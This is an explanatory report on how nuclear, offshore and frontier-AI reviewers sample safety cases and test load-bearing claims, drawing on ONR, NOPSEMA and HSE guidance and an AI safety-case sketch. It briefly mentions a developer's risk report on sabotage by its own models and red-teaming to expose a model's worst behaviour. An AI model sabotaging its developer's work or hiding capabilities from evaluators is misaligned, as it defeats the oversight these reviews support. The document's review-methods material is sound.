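# How reviewers sample safety cases and test the claims that matter most, from nuclear and offshore regulation to frontier AI

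## What a safety case is and why reviewers read only part of it

A safety case is a company's reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that one of its systems is safe enough for a particular use. Companies that run nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and other hazardous systems write safety cases, usually before a major decision such as starting up a reactor, and a regulator or other outside body reviews them. More recently, researchers, governments and AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Reviewers usually can't check all of a large safety case, so they have to choose what to examine.

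### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is something the company asserts. The evidence is the data and documents it can point to, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026, gives an example about nuclear fuel. The claim is that the fuel will hold in its radioactive fission products during normal operation and in the faults the designers anticipate. The argument might be that the fuel never gets hot enough to burst the metal tube around it. The evidence would include temperature calculations, a report validating the computer code that produced them, experiments on the fuel, and the operating record of similar reactors.

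A safety case has to explain why its test results are enough, not just present them. In *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, Dallas (2022) warns ONR's inspectors about submissions with vast amounts of evidence and very little argument, and about those with a long argument and hardly any evidence.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched what an early case for AI might look like. Their imagined model has a trillion parameters, and anyone with a free account can use it. The top claim is that the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people stays below one in ten million per year. The case rests on inability, meaning that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm even if it tries. To show this, the developer consults experts on where to draw "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, then shows that the model falls short of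 every line. The evidence consists of the record of that consultation, the test results and the scripts that produced them, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack the model to find its worst behaviour), and a forecast of how much more capable the model could become after release, since users keep finding better prompts and tools. The sketch leaves a buffer for a year of such gains and for some further training. Once the model has used up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

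No test could directly measure a risk of one in ten million per year, so the case depends almost entirely on the argument that the red lines are in the right places and that the tests brought out everything the model can do. Buhl and colleagues do not say that a case structured this way would be sound. They also expected that once models gained seriously dangerous capabilities, developers would need other arguments, namely that safeguards will hold or that the model will not use what it can do.

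A claim often has several lines of argument under it, which safety engineers call legs. Sometimes one leg is enough to support the claim. If the claim is that a pipe has no dangerous crack, manufacturing records might be one leg and ultrasonic inspection another, and either might be enough on its own. Other claims need every leg. ONR gives the example of an overall safety report with separate legs for sound design, sound construction and sound operation. All three are needed, because a good design that someone builds badly is not safe. A reviewer who counts legs without checking whether the claim needs all of them can overestimate the strength of the case.

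A load-bearing claim is one whose failure would overturn the conclusion of the safety case or greatly weaken it. In the AI sketch, the claim that the tests brought out the model's full ability is load-bearing, because the inability argument fails if that claim is false. The sketch also includes an AI assistant that watches for misuse and flags it to staff. This is a useful precaution, but a sound inability argument would hold without it. Dallas applies much the same test when a company's representative gives an inspector a spoken assurance without supporting documents. One ground for accepting the assurance is that the case would hold without it. If the matter is central, the inspector should insist on evidence, even if the company has to repeat the work behind the original assertion.

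### From fixed rules to the operator's own argument

Safety regulators once mostly checked that products followed set design rules. As Buhl and colleagues recount, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt this approach, because it did little to make companies assess the safety of their own systems as a whole. For the offshore industry, the decisive accident was the explosion and fire that killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in July 1988. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that the law should require the operator of every installation to submit a safety case to the regulator. In 1991 the government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, which began preparing the new regime. The European Union adopted the idea for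 its own waters after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. Britain responded with new regulations that replaced the 2005 set in its territorial sea and on its continental shelf, as HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* explains.

Australia has a similar regime under the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). NOPSEMA's *The safety case in context* (2022) calls it goal-setting rather than prescriptive. The law sets the general level of safety, and the operator decides how to reach it on its own facility and must justify that decision. NOPSEMA focuses on major accident events, those that could kill several people at or near a facility, because they are so rare that day-to-day problems tend to draw attention away from them. The safety case forces the operator to think about them.

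The goal in both countries is to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost or difficulty of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, a test that favours safety. A platform operator could hardly refuse to put a few more gas detectors in a pump room, but it might reasonably decline to rebuild the platform to move the sleeping quarters a few metres further from the pumps. ALARP adds to a reviewer's work because the reviewer has to consider the measures the operator left out as well as those in the document.

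ONR cites Cullen's view, from his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that such regimes should make people think hard about how to reduce risks. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics have argued that safety cases create false assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult both to write and to review.

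### Who owns the case and what a permission means

HSE defines the dutyholder as the person or organisation that creates a risk, and British law makes the dutyholder responsible for controlling it. The dutyholder also owns the safety case. Contractors may do much of the work, but ONR expects the dutyholder to understand the case, including its assumptions and limits, well enough to manage the plant by it. The dutyholder also bears the burden of proof, because a system is assumed to be unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A submission therefore fails if it is muddled, and Dallas tells inspectors not to be unduly reluctant to reject a muddled one.

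The regulator decides whether the activity may go ahead. In Australia, according to NOPSEMA's *Safety cases and validation*, nobody may construct, install, operate, modify or decommission an offshore facility without a safety case in force for that stage of its life. On British nuclear sites, the operator may not pass certain points in a project, called hold points, until ONR releases them (ONR, *Nuclear Safety Permissioning*, 2023).

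After sampling the evidence, ONR decides whether the dutyholder's assertion that it is safe to proceed is adequate (*Regulatory Permissioning*, 2023). A permission therefore means that ONR has found the dutyholder's case adequate for one particular step, not that it has checked every claim. The dutyholder remains legally responsible for the risk.

Under NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025), assessors generally start by assuming that the information in the safety case is correct, and judge on that basis whether the case meets the regulations. Inspectors later visit the facility to check whether the operator is doing what it promised. ONR does not assess some proposals at all. It can accept a submission for information only and let the operator proceed under its own arrangements, so an outsider cannot judge the quality of the argument from the lack of an objection.

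### Why complete checking is rare

Dallas writes that assessing a submission in its entirety is "seldom possible or necessary". NOPSEMA likewise considers it impractical to assess every aspect of a safety case in detail. Both regulators sample, meaning they examine selected parts and use them to judge the whole. Nuclear inspectors read the top-level claims broadly, then spend most of their effort where a weakness would matter most or where the design is new or uncertain. An inspector checking the fuel claim might follow the temperature calculation down to the experiments behind the computer code and never open the files on decommissioning.

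The volume of paper is one reason reviewers don't read more of a safety case. A typical nuclear safety case has an overall safety report at the top, which should make sense on its own. The next layer contains reports on design, construction, operation, radioactive waste and decommissioning, and the layer below that contains the analysis reports, experimental data, maintenance schedules and training records. Several layers of references can separate a claim from the data that support it. AI can now produce some of this material, and ONR's 2026 guide added an expectation that dutyholders disclose where they have used AI to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis.

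Regulators are also short of people who can judge the material. A nuclear case needs specialists in several disciplines. ONR can hire contractors to advise, but only its own inspectors can make the regulatory decision. A review of HSE for Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2023) found that HSE, like other regulators, was managing difficulties with resources and recruitment. Regulators work to deadlines too. NOPSEMA has 90 days to respond to a new safety case and 30 days for a revised one, although it may reply that it cannot decide yet and propose a timetable. ONR typically advises operators to plan for three months, depending on the scope and quality of the submission.

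Dallas also remarked that complete checking is seldom necessary. That would be true even if reviewers had more staff and time, because the dutyholder is supposed to have done the checking already. ONR expects a submission to have passed the company's own peer review, independent safety assessment and nuclear safety committee before formal regulatory work begins. When a project is urgent, inspectors may take a mature draft to become familiar with it, but they should give no formal feedback until the company has given the document final approval. Otherwise ONR would lose some of its independence and could undermine the company's internal checks.

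Outside reviewers examine the case because the company's own checking has known weaknesses. Inside the company, safety competes with cost, production and project deadlines. Dallas adds that organisations are prone to groupthink and may not know about better practice elsewhere in the industry. A serious error in an inspector's sample is therefore both a fault in the plant's justification and a sign that the company's internal reviewers missed it. They may also have missed errors in parts the inspector has not checked.

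### Safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI

The AI company that builds a frontier model, the developer, writes the model's safety case. The reviewer, who may be a regulator, a government institute or an auditor, judges the case from outside the company. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the reviewer's findings inform whoever decides on release, such as the company's board or a regulator.

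Developers began with safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and list the precautions to take at each threshold. By the time Buhl and colleagues wrote, 16 companies had promised to publish one before the AI Action Summit of 2025. A safety case covers a single system. It has to show that the developer followed its framework, and also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release in the way the developer has chosen.

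A developer may publish such an argument under a different name, such as a risk report, which sets out how much risk the developer thinks its models pose and why. Reviewers can treat it as a safety case. In 2025 Anthropic published a risk report about sabotage by its models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it. The British government's AI Security Institute has worked on how developers could construct safety cases.

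Reviewers of frontier AI safety cases have less support than nuclear inspectors. Buhl and colleagues said that the method for writing these cases was unfinished, and that developers and regulators still had to build the processes and staff to review them. If a developer has no equivalent of the nuclear safety committee, the reviewer can't assume that someone competent has already checked the whole document, so finding no problems in a sample is weaker evidence that the unread parts are sound. The reviewer may also have only days or weeks, compared with ONR's three months. That is enough time to test only a few claims properly, so the reviewer has to decide which to check first.

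## How nuclear inspectors choose and examine their samples

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors written guidance on what to check first. The guide, NS-TAST-GD-096 by Dallas, applies to security plans as well as safety cases. It is advisory and leaves much to the inspector's judgement, including whether to assess a submission at all.

Before starting, an inspector should know why ONR wants the assessment, what it should cover, and whether they have the expertise for it. Often the assessment helps a colleague decide whether to permit something, such as restarting a reactor after a modification. The findings have to bear on that decision, and following interesting but unrelated problems uses up the time that sampling should save.

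### Where inspectors look

ONR's *Risk-informed and targeted engagements (RITE)* (2024), a policy for all its inspectors, uses "targeting" to mean choosing which areas to sample. It gives priority to the most serious risks, the hazards that the dutyholder controls least well, and matters where ONR needs to establish whether the dutyholder is obeying the law.

A reactor pressure vessel, the steel vessel that holds the core, may be unlikely to fail, but ONR still wants strong evidence of its integrity because so much depends on it. Inspectors also look for single events that could defeat several protections at once. For example, a load that falls from a crane might do little nuclear damage but break open a nearby chemical store and release noxious gas. Inspectors also look closely at serious hazards that the company controls largely through procedures and instructions.

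A company cannot exclude a topic from inspection just by calling it low-risk. If the analysis behind that view is novel, complex or very uncertain, inspectors may examine its assumptions. ONR also advises inspectors who are checking how a site manages its safety documents to ask colleagues about the company's earlier safety cases, and to consider any persistent shortcomings when deciding the inspection's scope and depth.

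Within a single safety case, the inspector reads the top-level claims and then takes most samples from areas of high significance, novelty or uncertainty. Suppose a company wants to load a new type of fuel into an old reactor. The claim that the fuel will hold in its radioactive products is highly significant, the metal of the new fuel tubes is novel, and nobody is quite sure how it behaves at very high temperatures. The inspector should spend most of their time on these areas. The crane that lifts the fuel has not changed in twenty years, so it might get one sample or none.

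Some samples should still come from areas of lower significance. Dallas justifies this only by citing ONR's enforcement policy, but there are also practical reasons. A company that knew inspectors never opened certain chapters could neglect them with little risk. The company also often decides which areas are of low significance, and that judgment is untested until someone examines those areas.

The broad reading can also turn up signs of trouble. In its 2026 guide, ONR lists symptoms it has seen in poor cases. A case may play down difficulties, or defer readily fixable problems to an action plan with uncertain dates. It may rely on expert judgement that nobody has challenged, or justify an ageing plant from its original design. Sometimes the ALARP argument is added only after the company has made its decisions. These symptoms are better for choosing samples than for reaching conclusions,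 because a sound case could show one of them and a dangerous case could show none.

### Writing down expectations before reading

Dallas warns inspectors against passive reading. Before reading much of the submission, the inspector should list what it ought to contain, using legal requirements, relevant good practice and their own knowledge of the subject. Relevant good practice means methods that ONR has already judged good enough to meet a particular requirement. The inspector starts sampling the company's work only after making the list, and compares the work with it.

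The main benefit is that the inspector notices what is missing. A reader who follows the authors' chapters in order will think about the same topics they did, and so may miss a hazard they forgot. According to Dallas, omissions are often the most serious shortcomings. For the new fuel, an inspector might list a failure of the cooling pumps, a rapid rise in power, and the years the fuel will spend in a storage pond after use. If the company has analysed the reactor in great detail but said nothing about the pond, the inspector will notice. Without the list, the inspector might have found the reactor analysis so reassuring that they missed the gap.

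The comparison also exposes unstated assumptions and boundaries. If the inspector expected the analysis to cover forty years and the calculations stop at thirty, someone has assumed that the plant will close or that nothing will change. Dallas wants inspectors to check whether these hidden assumptions are valid, along with those the company states.

Engineers reviewing the ventilation of the UK HPR1000, a pressurised water reactor design, had instructions to work in much the same order. They were to study ventilation in modern reactors of that type first, including operating experience and any modifications plants had needed, and then use the results to assess the new design. The comparison would cover only reactors whose ventilation had very similar safety functions, unless there were compelling reasons to go wider.

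Inspectors should revisit their expectations from time to time as they come to understand the plant better. Dallas also suggests asking the company to present its case at a meeting, which helps the inspector understand it faster. It would be sensible to write the first list before that meeting, since a good presentation can steer an inspector towards the company's view of what matters.

Inspectors' expectations come largely from established practice, which Dallas accepts is only a starting point when the circumstances are different. Their list of expectations is therefore likely to be weakest for a novel design, where they should do most of their sampling. There, they have to rely more on the physics of the hazard and on specialist advice.

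### The deep slice

For detailed work, Dallas recommends what ONR calls a "deep thin slice". The inspector picks a narrow topic and follows it from the claim, through as many layers of references as necessary, to the underlying technical evidence.

In the fuel example, the inspector might choose the claim that the new tubes will not burst if a cooling pump fails. The argument for this claim is that the metal stays below a certain temperature. A calculation report gives the peak temperature, and the calculation depends on a computer code. A validation report compares the code's predictions with experiments, and the experimental records are in a separate file.

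At each step the inspector checks whether the lower document supports the one above it. Does the calculation use the power at which the company intends to run the reactor? Did the engineers use the version of the code that the validation report describes? Suppose both answers are yes, but the validation experiments stopped 200 degrees below the peak temperature in the calculation. The code may still be right at the higher temperature, but nobody has shown that it is. An inspector who read only one of the two reports could easily have found it satisfactory.

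Dallas describes the technique as very good at revealing generic weaknesses, despite its narrow focus. He gives no data, but the likely reason is that the same organisation produced the rest of the safety case, using the same procedures and often the same people and software. If an engineer used a code outside its tested range and the company's internal checks didn't catch it, other calculations that went through the same checks may have the same fault.

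Examining a slice of the safety case works best for finding weaknesses with a common cause. A slice through the fuel analysis could reveal that the company routinely uses its computer codes outside the conditions they are valid for, but it would be very unlikely to reveal a wrong figure typed into an unrelated flooding calculation. So a slice with no problems is decent evidence that the company's methods are sound, but poor evidence that there are no isolated mistakes elsewhere.

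### How many samples and how deep

Dallas gives a number of samples only for inspections, where three or four are generally enough. This is a rule of thumb from a regulator with experience of the industry. It has no statistical derivation, and it does not mean that four samples are enough for a whole safety case. The inspector should choose the samples according to a plan made beforehand.

When time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples but examine each one just as deeply. A shallow look at ten calculations might confirm that they exist but show little about whether they are correct. In the fuel example, an inspector would find the mismatch only by going as far as the experimental records. Examining samples in depth also helps the inspector defend a judgement if it is challenged in court or reviewed by an inquiry after an accident.

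According to Dallas, ONR may sample a narrower range of areas when it is short of time. A dutyholder's hurry may affect how soon ONR starts, but inspectors shouldn't let it change the scope or depth they consider necessary.

The inspector should choose the samples. If there is an overriding reason to let the dutyholder choose, the inspector has to rule out the possibility that the dutyholder has picked its best work.

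When an inspector finds a weakness, Dallas advises pursuing it, because it is "most unlikely to be an isolated case". The inspector takes further samples to see how widespread the problem is, but checks them only for that weakness. After finding the gap in the fuel experiments, the inspector might open five other calculations, look up the highest temperature in each and compare it with the range the tests covered. That takes far less time than examining five more slices, and it shows whether the company made the mistake once or makes it regularly.

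If the dutyholder has already found the weakness, the inspector would expect either a justification for the present arrangements or a plan to fix it, including interim measures. Further sampling should establish whether that solution is adequate.

New information can justify changing the sample, although Dallas also warns against expanding the work without good reason. ONR acknowledges in its targeting policy that sampling can leave shortfalls unrevealed. But if the inspector has recorded a reasonable basis for choosing the sample, and the sample shows good compliance, the inspector should not need to widen it merely to keep searching for faults. ONR's justification is that the legal duties rest with the dutyholder.

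That is a good reason for a regulator with limited staff to stop, but it is not evidence that the unread material is sound. A flooding calculation is no more likely to be correct because somebody else is legally responsible for it. The written rationale is more useful here, because it lets a later reader see what the inspector expected the sample to reveal and judge whether it could have done so.

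### Spoken assurances, real plant and gaps between specialists

Inspectors often get answers to their questions in conversation. Suppose the inspector asks about the missing high-temperature experiments, and an engineer replies that a colleague ran them years ago and the results were fine. Dallas says an inspector may accept an unsupported assurance if the safety case would hold without it, if earlier ONR work established the same thing, or if the statement is purely factual or too simple to be easily misunderstood. The inspector may also accept it if the speaker is competent, well informed and empowered to make the statement, and isn't just repeating what somebody else told them.

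Formally, any one of these grounds is enough, which looks lenient because people can be clear, factual and wrong. The protection against this is the separate rule that central matters need evidence. The engineer's answer about the experiments fails that rule, whatever its other merits, and it is also second-hand.

If the inspector does accept an assurance, the written record should name the person who gave it. Naming them makes the statement traceable and reminds them that they are answering formally for the company.

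A safety case can also get the design right but describe a condition that the company intends to reach, or one that the plant was in years ago. Dallas therefore wants inspectors to test claims against the real plant, preferably in person, and to check specific features instead of making a general tour. If the fuel case relies on a backup pump starting within ten seconds, the inspector could find that pump, read its test records and ask the operators how they run the test. If the company is not following the procedures it described, the site inspector has to decide whether to take enforcement action.

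Dividing the work among ONR's specialists can also leave gaps. A fuel specialist might check the temperature at which the reactor should shut down and assume that a control specialist will deal with the sensor. The control specialist might test the sensor's electronics and assume that the fuel specialist has allowed for its delay. Both would have done their own work competently without checking whether the reactor will shut down in time. Dallas advises inspectors to identify the boundaries between specialisms at the start and agree who will cover them. The same applies where ONR's responsibilities meet those of another regulator.

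### Deciding what is adequate

After examining the samples, the inspector has to judge whether the submission is adequate. This is usually straightforward against a fixed rule, but harder where the law sets a goal, such as ALARP. For goals, inspectors usually compare the case with relevant good practice. The dutyholder may use a different method if it can show that it still meets the goal. The inspector should state in the report how far the case meets the relevant practice, and avoid vague statements that it meets the intent of ONR's principles.

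Dallas's standard for the inspector's own work is what a reasonable person with suitable qualifications and experience would have done. Records matter a great deal because an accident may happen years after the assessment, when an inspector who made a defensible decision may be unable to prove it without them.

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a taskforce report on British nuclear regulation, contrasts the rules-based tradition of the United States with the goal-based approach of Britain, Canada and Finland. Detailed rules leave inspectors less discretion than goals, which require them to decide how much is enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is moving towards goals for advanced reactors, so its reviewers will probably have to make more of these judgements.

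At the end of a formal assessment for a permission, ONR's inspector rates the submission by colour. Most dutyholders should get mainly green ratings.

| Rating | Typical findings | ONR's response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The case generally meets relevant good practice, with only minor shortfalls | Give feedback, take no formal action and recommend permission |
| Amber | There is a significant shortfall against good practice, or a significant or systematic failure in the quality of the case | Seek improvement, consider withholding permission and track the problem until the company has resolved it |
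| Red | There is a major breach of standards necessary for safety, or the case has major inadequacies that need prompt intervention | Demand improvement from the company's leaders and withhold permission; if the case was meant to support continued operation, direct a shutdown |

The inspector chooses the colour that fits best overall. Submitting late or needing a lot of help from ONR can count against the company, so the colour reflects more than the danger of the plant. A reader who wants to know about one particular risk has to read the underlying findings.

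Improvements that the company makes after ONR intervenes do not raise the rating. In the fuel example, the inspector might rate the submission amber because of the missing experiments. The company then runs them at the right temperature, the tubes hold, and ONR permits the new fuel. The rating stays amber because it applies to the document that the company formally submitted after its own reviewers had approved it. Changing the rating to green would remove the record that those reviewers missed the problem and give the company credit for work that ONR had to prompt.

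Dallas wants the follow-up in such cases to focus on why the company's internal process failed. Answers that only clarify the submission don't count as improvements and don't affect the rating. Inspectors don't rate early drafts either, because a draft is supposed to be incomplete.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government became concerned that British nuclear regulation was too slow and expensive. A taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported in November 2025 and made 47 recommendations. Fingleton concluded that regulators frequently made decisions that were too conservative and costly for the risk involved. He partly blamed a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. He also wanted safety cases to return to their original purpose as documents for the dutyholder's own use, rather than "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

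Besides ONR, he blamed companies for failing to challenge excessive demands or control their costs, and government departments for being slow and indecisive. He also acknowledged that the sector had an excellent safety record and that most of the organisations he consulted thought highly of its regulators. To let people speak openly, the main text of his report does not directly cite the consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies. This makes it hard for outsiders to check how common the disproportionate decisions were.

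The taskforce found that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, as ONR explained in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). If a safety case doubles in length and the inspector has the same number of weeks to sample it, the share that anyone outside the company reads falls by half. Shorter cases could therefore improve regulatory checking as well as cut costs, provided companies remove repetition and keep the evidence.

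ONR first responded to this point with its new safety case guide in June 2026. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presented the guide as a way to make safety cases practical documents again. The guide replaced two older ones, one on the content of safety cases and one on the reviews that sites normally carry out every ten years. ONR cut a lot of repetition but did not fundamentally change the standards it expects, apart from the new expectations about AI. The appendices keep the lessons of the review into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

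A larger change may come from the Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge nuclear safety cases. ONR consulted on a new edition between 27 July and 18 September 2026, and *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for the final version. The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps the familiar approach to sampling. Inspectors should match their effort to the risk and take account of novelty, uncertainty and the dutyholder's performance. Where the hazard is high or the risk is poorly understood, they may focus mainly on the hazard itself and so rely less on the dutyholder's estimate of how likely an accident is.

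The draft also changes when inspectors should stop asking for safety improvements. The existing principles contain "basic safety objectives", which are low levels of radiation dose or risk. In the consultation document, ONR (2026) proposes replacing them with "regulatory focus levels". If a plant meets the level, inspectors should not ask for further improvements, even where some would be technically possible.

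Several of the new levels would be higher than the old ones. For a member of the public outside the site, the annual level for normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose). For a site employee who doesn't work directly with radiation, it would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. ONR compares the employee level with an existing code of practice, under which companies should make annual doses above 1 millisievert unlikely. One of the off-site levels for fault conditions would rise from 0.01 to 0.1.

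These levels could free inspectors to spend more time on serious risks. However, an inspector's only evidence that a plant meets a level is often the dutyholder's dose calculation, and for accidents there may be no measurement to compare it with. If the dutyholder has used its computer code outside the range in which it was tested, even a result well below the level may be weak evidence that the plant meets it. The inspector therefore still has to test the calculation before using its result to justify moving on to other risks. ONR also stresses that the levels are not targets for dutyholders, and it intends to revise the risk framework again once a government panel has reported on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

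Two other changes affect inspectors more directly. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a new ONR policy emphasising that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept and is not prescribed by law. A company's departure from the expected method therefore gives an inspector reason to ask questions, but does not by itself establish a breach. ONR and the environmental regulators have also revised the Generic Design Assessment, in which they examine a new reactor design before anyone commits to building it. *ONR, EA and NRW streamline new reactor approvals* (LNB News, 2026) reports that the regulators now aim to finish in two years and may use assessments by regulators abroad. If a foreign regulator also worked by sampling, ONR's inspectors will need to know which parts it examined before they decide what they can skip.

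The sampling guide appears not to have changed. Its latest issue dates from December 2022, when ONR updated it for a new record-keeping system and template, and its next major review is not due until November 2027. It still refers inspectors to one of the two safety case guides that ONR replaced in June 2026. The government expects to complete the wider reforms by the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), but Wangmo reports that a think tank, the Centre for British Progress, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by September 2026.

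## How offshore regulators select topics and decide within a fixed period

Offshore assessors have less freedom than nuclear inspectors. In Australia, NOPSEMA has written down which matters its assessors must always examine, how many other topics they must choose, how often they may ask the operator for more information and how long they have. British offshore assessors follow a timetable that gives each step a range of days. Operators can read these rules too, which affects how they write safety cases.

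### What Australian assessors always examine

NOPSEMA starts with clerical checks and can return a submission that fails them. Assessors then read the safety case broadly to judge whether it suits the facility and covers everything the regulations require.

Assessors always examine a few matters in detail. They check whether the operator has identified which of its control measures are critical to safety, such as the valves that cut off gas from the seabed. They also examine the formal safety assessment, the operator's own study of its major hazards. In it, the operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident event, assess how likely and how severe each event would be, and identify the measures that would reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Assessors must also examine the safety management system and the workforce's part in preparing the case.

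If the operator has missed a hazard, the safety case will contain no controls for that hazard, and an assessor who samples only from the operator's list of events can't select it. This is a good reason to check the list itself every time.

Another reason to check the list of critical controls is that an operator could be tempted to leave off a control that often breaks down. Under regulations that took effect in June 2025, an operator that loses or removes a listed control must submit a revised safety case, with exceptions for situations such as testing, so a shorter list means fewer revisions. The Minister for Resources' *Explanatory Statement* (2024) presents this requirement as a clarification of when operators must revise.

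NOPSEMA checks some details of the compulsory subjects only by sampling. For example, an assessor might check how the operator searched for hazards across the whole facility, but examine the estimates of likelihood and severity for only two or three events.

### Choosing the topics

For a new safety case or a five-yearly revision, assessors also examine at least three topics in detail. Wherever possible, at least two of these are specific major accident events. NOPSEMA allows an exception if the case covers only a small part of the facility's life and few such events could happen.

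The lead assessor sets the scope of each assessment. Under NOPSEMA's *Assessment Policy* (2024), assessors spend most of their effort on the areas that contribute most to the risk and on the most important controls. When choosing topics, they also consider uncertainty, novel technology, the timing and location of the work, and what earlier assessments, inspections and investigations found.

A new floating production vessel off north-western Australia might have a dozen major accident events in its safety case. The lead assessor might choose a gas leak from the riser, the pipe that brings gas up from the seabed, because it accounts for much of the risk. The second topic might be a mooring failure, because the vessel will start work in the cyclone season. The third could be how the operator manages temporary repairs, if inspectors found overdue repairs on one of its other vessels. Events such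 as a helicopter crash or a ship collision would get only the general reading.

The requirement to pick two major accident events stops assessors from spending their time on subjects that are easier to check. The third topic can be a problem that affects many events at once, such as poor repairs. An operator could probably guess that assessors will choose the riser, and could write that chapter with special care. The third topic would be harder to predict, especially if the choice depends on what inspectors saw elsewhere.

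If a vessel can disconnect from the riser and sail away, the person in charge may change when it stops being a production facility and becomes a ship. Assessors therefore also check whether the chain of command is clear at each stage.

### Taking the operator's word

Because NOPSEMA's assessors generally assume that the information in a safety case is correct, they test the operator's reasoning more than its facts. For the riser leak, they might ask whether the operator has considered a leak close to the sleeping quarters, and whether closing the valve within 60 seconds would be fast enough. They would generally take the operator's word that the valve does close within 60 seconds. An assessor can still notice a missing hazard without doubting anything the operator wrote.

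This saves a lot of time, but somebody still has to check the facts. Inspectors check some of them later, and NOPSEMA uses what it learns in an assessment to guide their visits. The operator also has a legal reason to be truthful. As NOPSEMA explains in *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025), running a facility contrary to its accepted safety case is a strict liability offence, so prosecutors do not have to prove intent. An operator that exaggerates the speed of its valve is therefore committed to that speed, and an inspector can time the valve.

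Inspection works less well for checking estimates. If the operator puts the chance of a riser leak at one in 10,000 per year, an inspector can't confirm that by visiting the vessel. Inspectors also usually arrive after NOPSEMA has accepted the case, when people may already be living and working on board.

Independent validation comes earlier, when a validator from outside the operator's organisation gives a written statement about the facility's design, construction and installation. Under NOPSEMA's *Validation Guideline* (2025), the regulator asks for validation of every proposed facility and every significant change that comes from a plan to modify or decommission an existing one. The operator proposes the validator and must satisfy NOPSEMA that this person is competent and independent and has enough access to data to form their own opinion.

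The operator and NOPSEMA must agree on what the validator will cover before the operator can submit the safety case, with a limited exception. They decide which safety-critical equipment the validator will examine and which engineering codes apply, and the validator confirms that those codes are appropriate. The law sets no deadline for this agreement, so some of the hardest discussions can take place before the 90-day assessment period starts, and the operator bears the cost of any delay.

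Validation is different from verification, which usually means checking that equipment works once it is in place. NOPSEMA separates them because combining them could create a deadlock. The operator can't install the equipment until NOPSEMA accepts the safety case, and NOPSEMA can't accept the case without the validation. Verification has to come later, and the operator explains in the safety case how it will be done.

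The validator looks at hardware and software, but not at procedures. For a new facility, the validator also has to establish that the safety measures are consistent with the formal safety assessment, but a mistake in that assessment could still get through. If the operator calculated that a gas fire would last one hour when it would really last two, the validator could confirm that the fire wall will survive for an hour and might miss the mistake unless the agreed scope included the fire calculation. NOPSEMA's assessors might also miss it unless they had chosen that fire as a topic.

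### Ninety days and two requests

NOPSEMA has 90 days to decide on a new safety case and 30 days to decide on a revision. If it misses the deadline, the case is not automatically accepted. The Minister for Resources explained that a late notice does not invalidate NOPSEMA's decision. Since the operator can't start work without an accepted case, it gains nothing by delaying the assessment.

NOPSEMA normally makes no more than two requests for further written information about a new safety case, and one about a revision. The operator gets at least 30 days to answer each request about a new case, or 10 days for a revision. Information it sends by the deadline becomes part of the safety case, so the operator has to comply with its answers as well as the original document. If it misses the deadline, NOPSEMA will generally decide using the information it already has.

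Without a limit on rounds of questions, an operator could save effort by submitting a thin case and using the assessors' questions to work out what to write. The assessors would then be designing the argument they were supposed to judge. The limit makes it risky to submit a thin case. NOPSEMA allows an extra round in exceptional circumstances, for example if the operator misunderstood the question or a small clarification would probably settle the matter, and assessors must record their reasons.

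The limit also makes it harder to examine a claim in depth. A nuclear inspector taking a deep slice can read each document before asking for the one that supports it, but an offshore assessor with two requests would have to guess which documents to ask for before seeing the first answer. Because of this limit and the assumption that submitted information is correct, most offshore topic assessments probably go less deep than a nuclear inspector's slice.

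NOPSEMA encourages operators to talk to it before and during the assessment. An operator with a novel design would benefit from using those discussions to find out what worries the assessors, rather than using one of its two formal rounds to do so.

### Rejection rather than conditions

If assessors still can't accept the case, NOPSEMA would rather reject it than ask more questions or accept it with conditions. The law permits conditions, but NOPSEMA uses them only in exceptional circumstances and with its chief executive's agreement. If it can't accept a case as it stands, it takes that as a sign that the case is poor.

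If NOPSEMA accepted a safety case on the condition that the operator finish its fire analysis within six months, the operator could start production first. It would then have less reason to hurry, and NOPSEMA would have to press it for the analysis. If NOPSEMA rejects the case instead, the operator has to finish the analysis before it earns anything.

Before rejecting a safety case, NOPSEMA must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to revise and resubmit it, which NOPSEMA takes to mean 180 days at most. A new assessment period then begins. If the second version also fails, NOPSEMA must reject it, although the operator can start again with a new submission. NOPSEMA also warns operators as soon as possible about serious problems that could lead to rejection.

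A careless first submission is therefore likely to delay a project by months rather than end it. The delay could still be expensive for an operator with a rig on hire.

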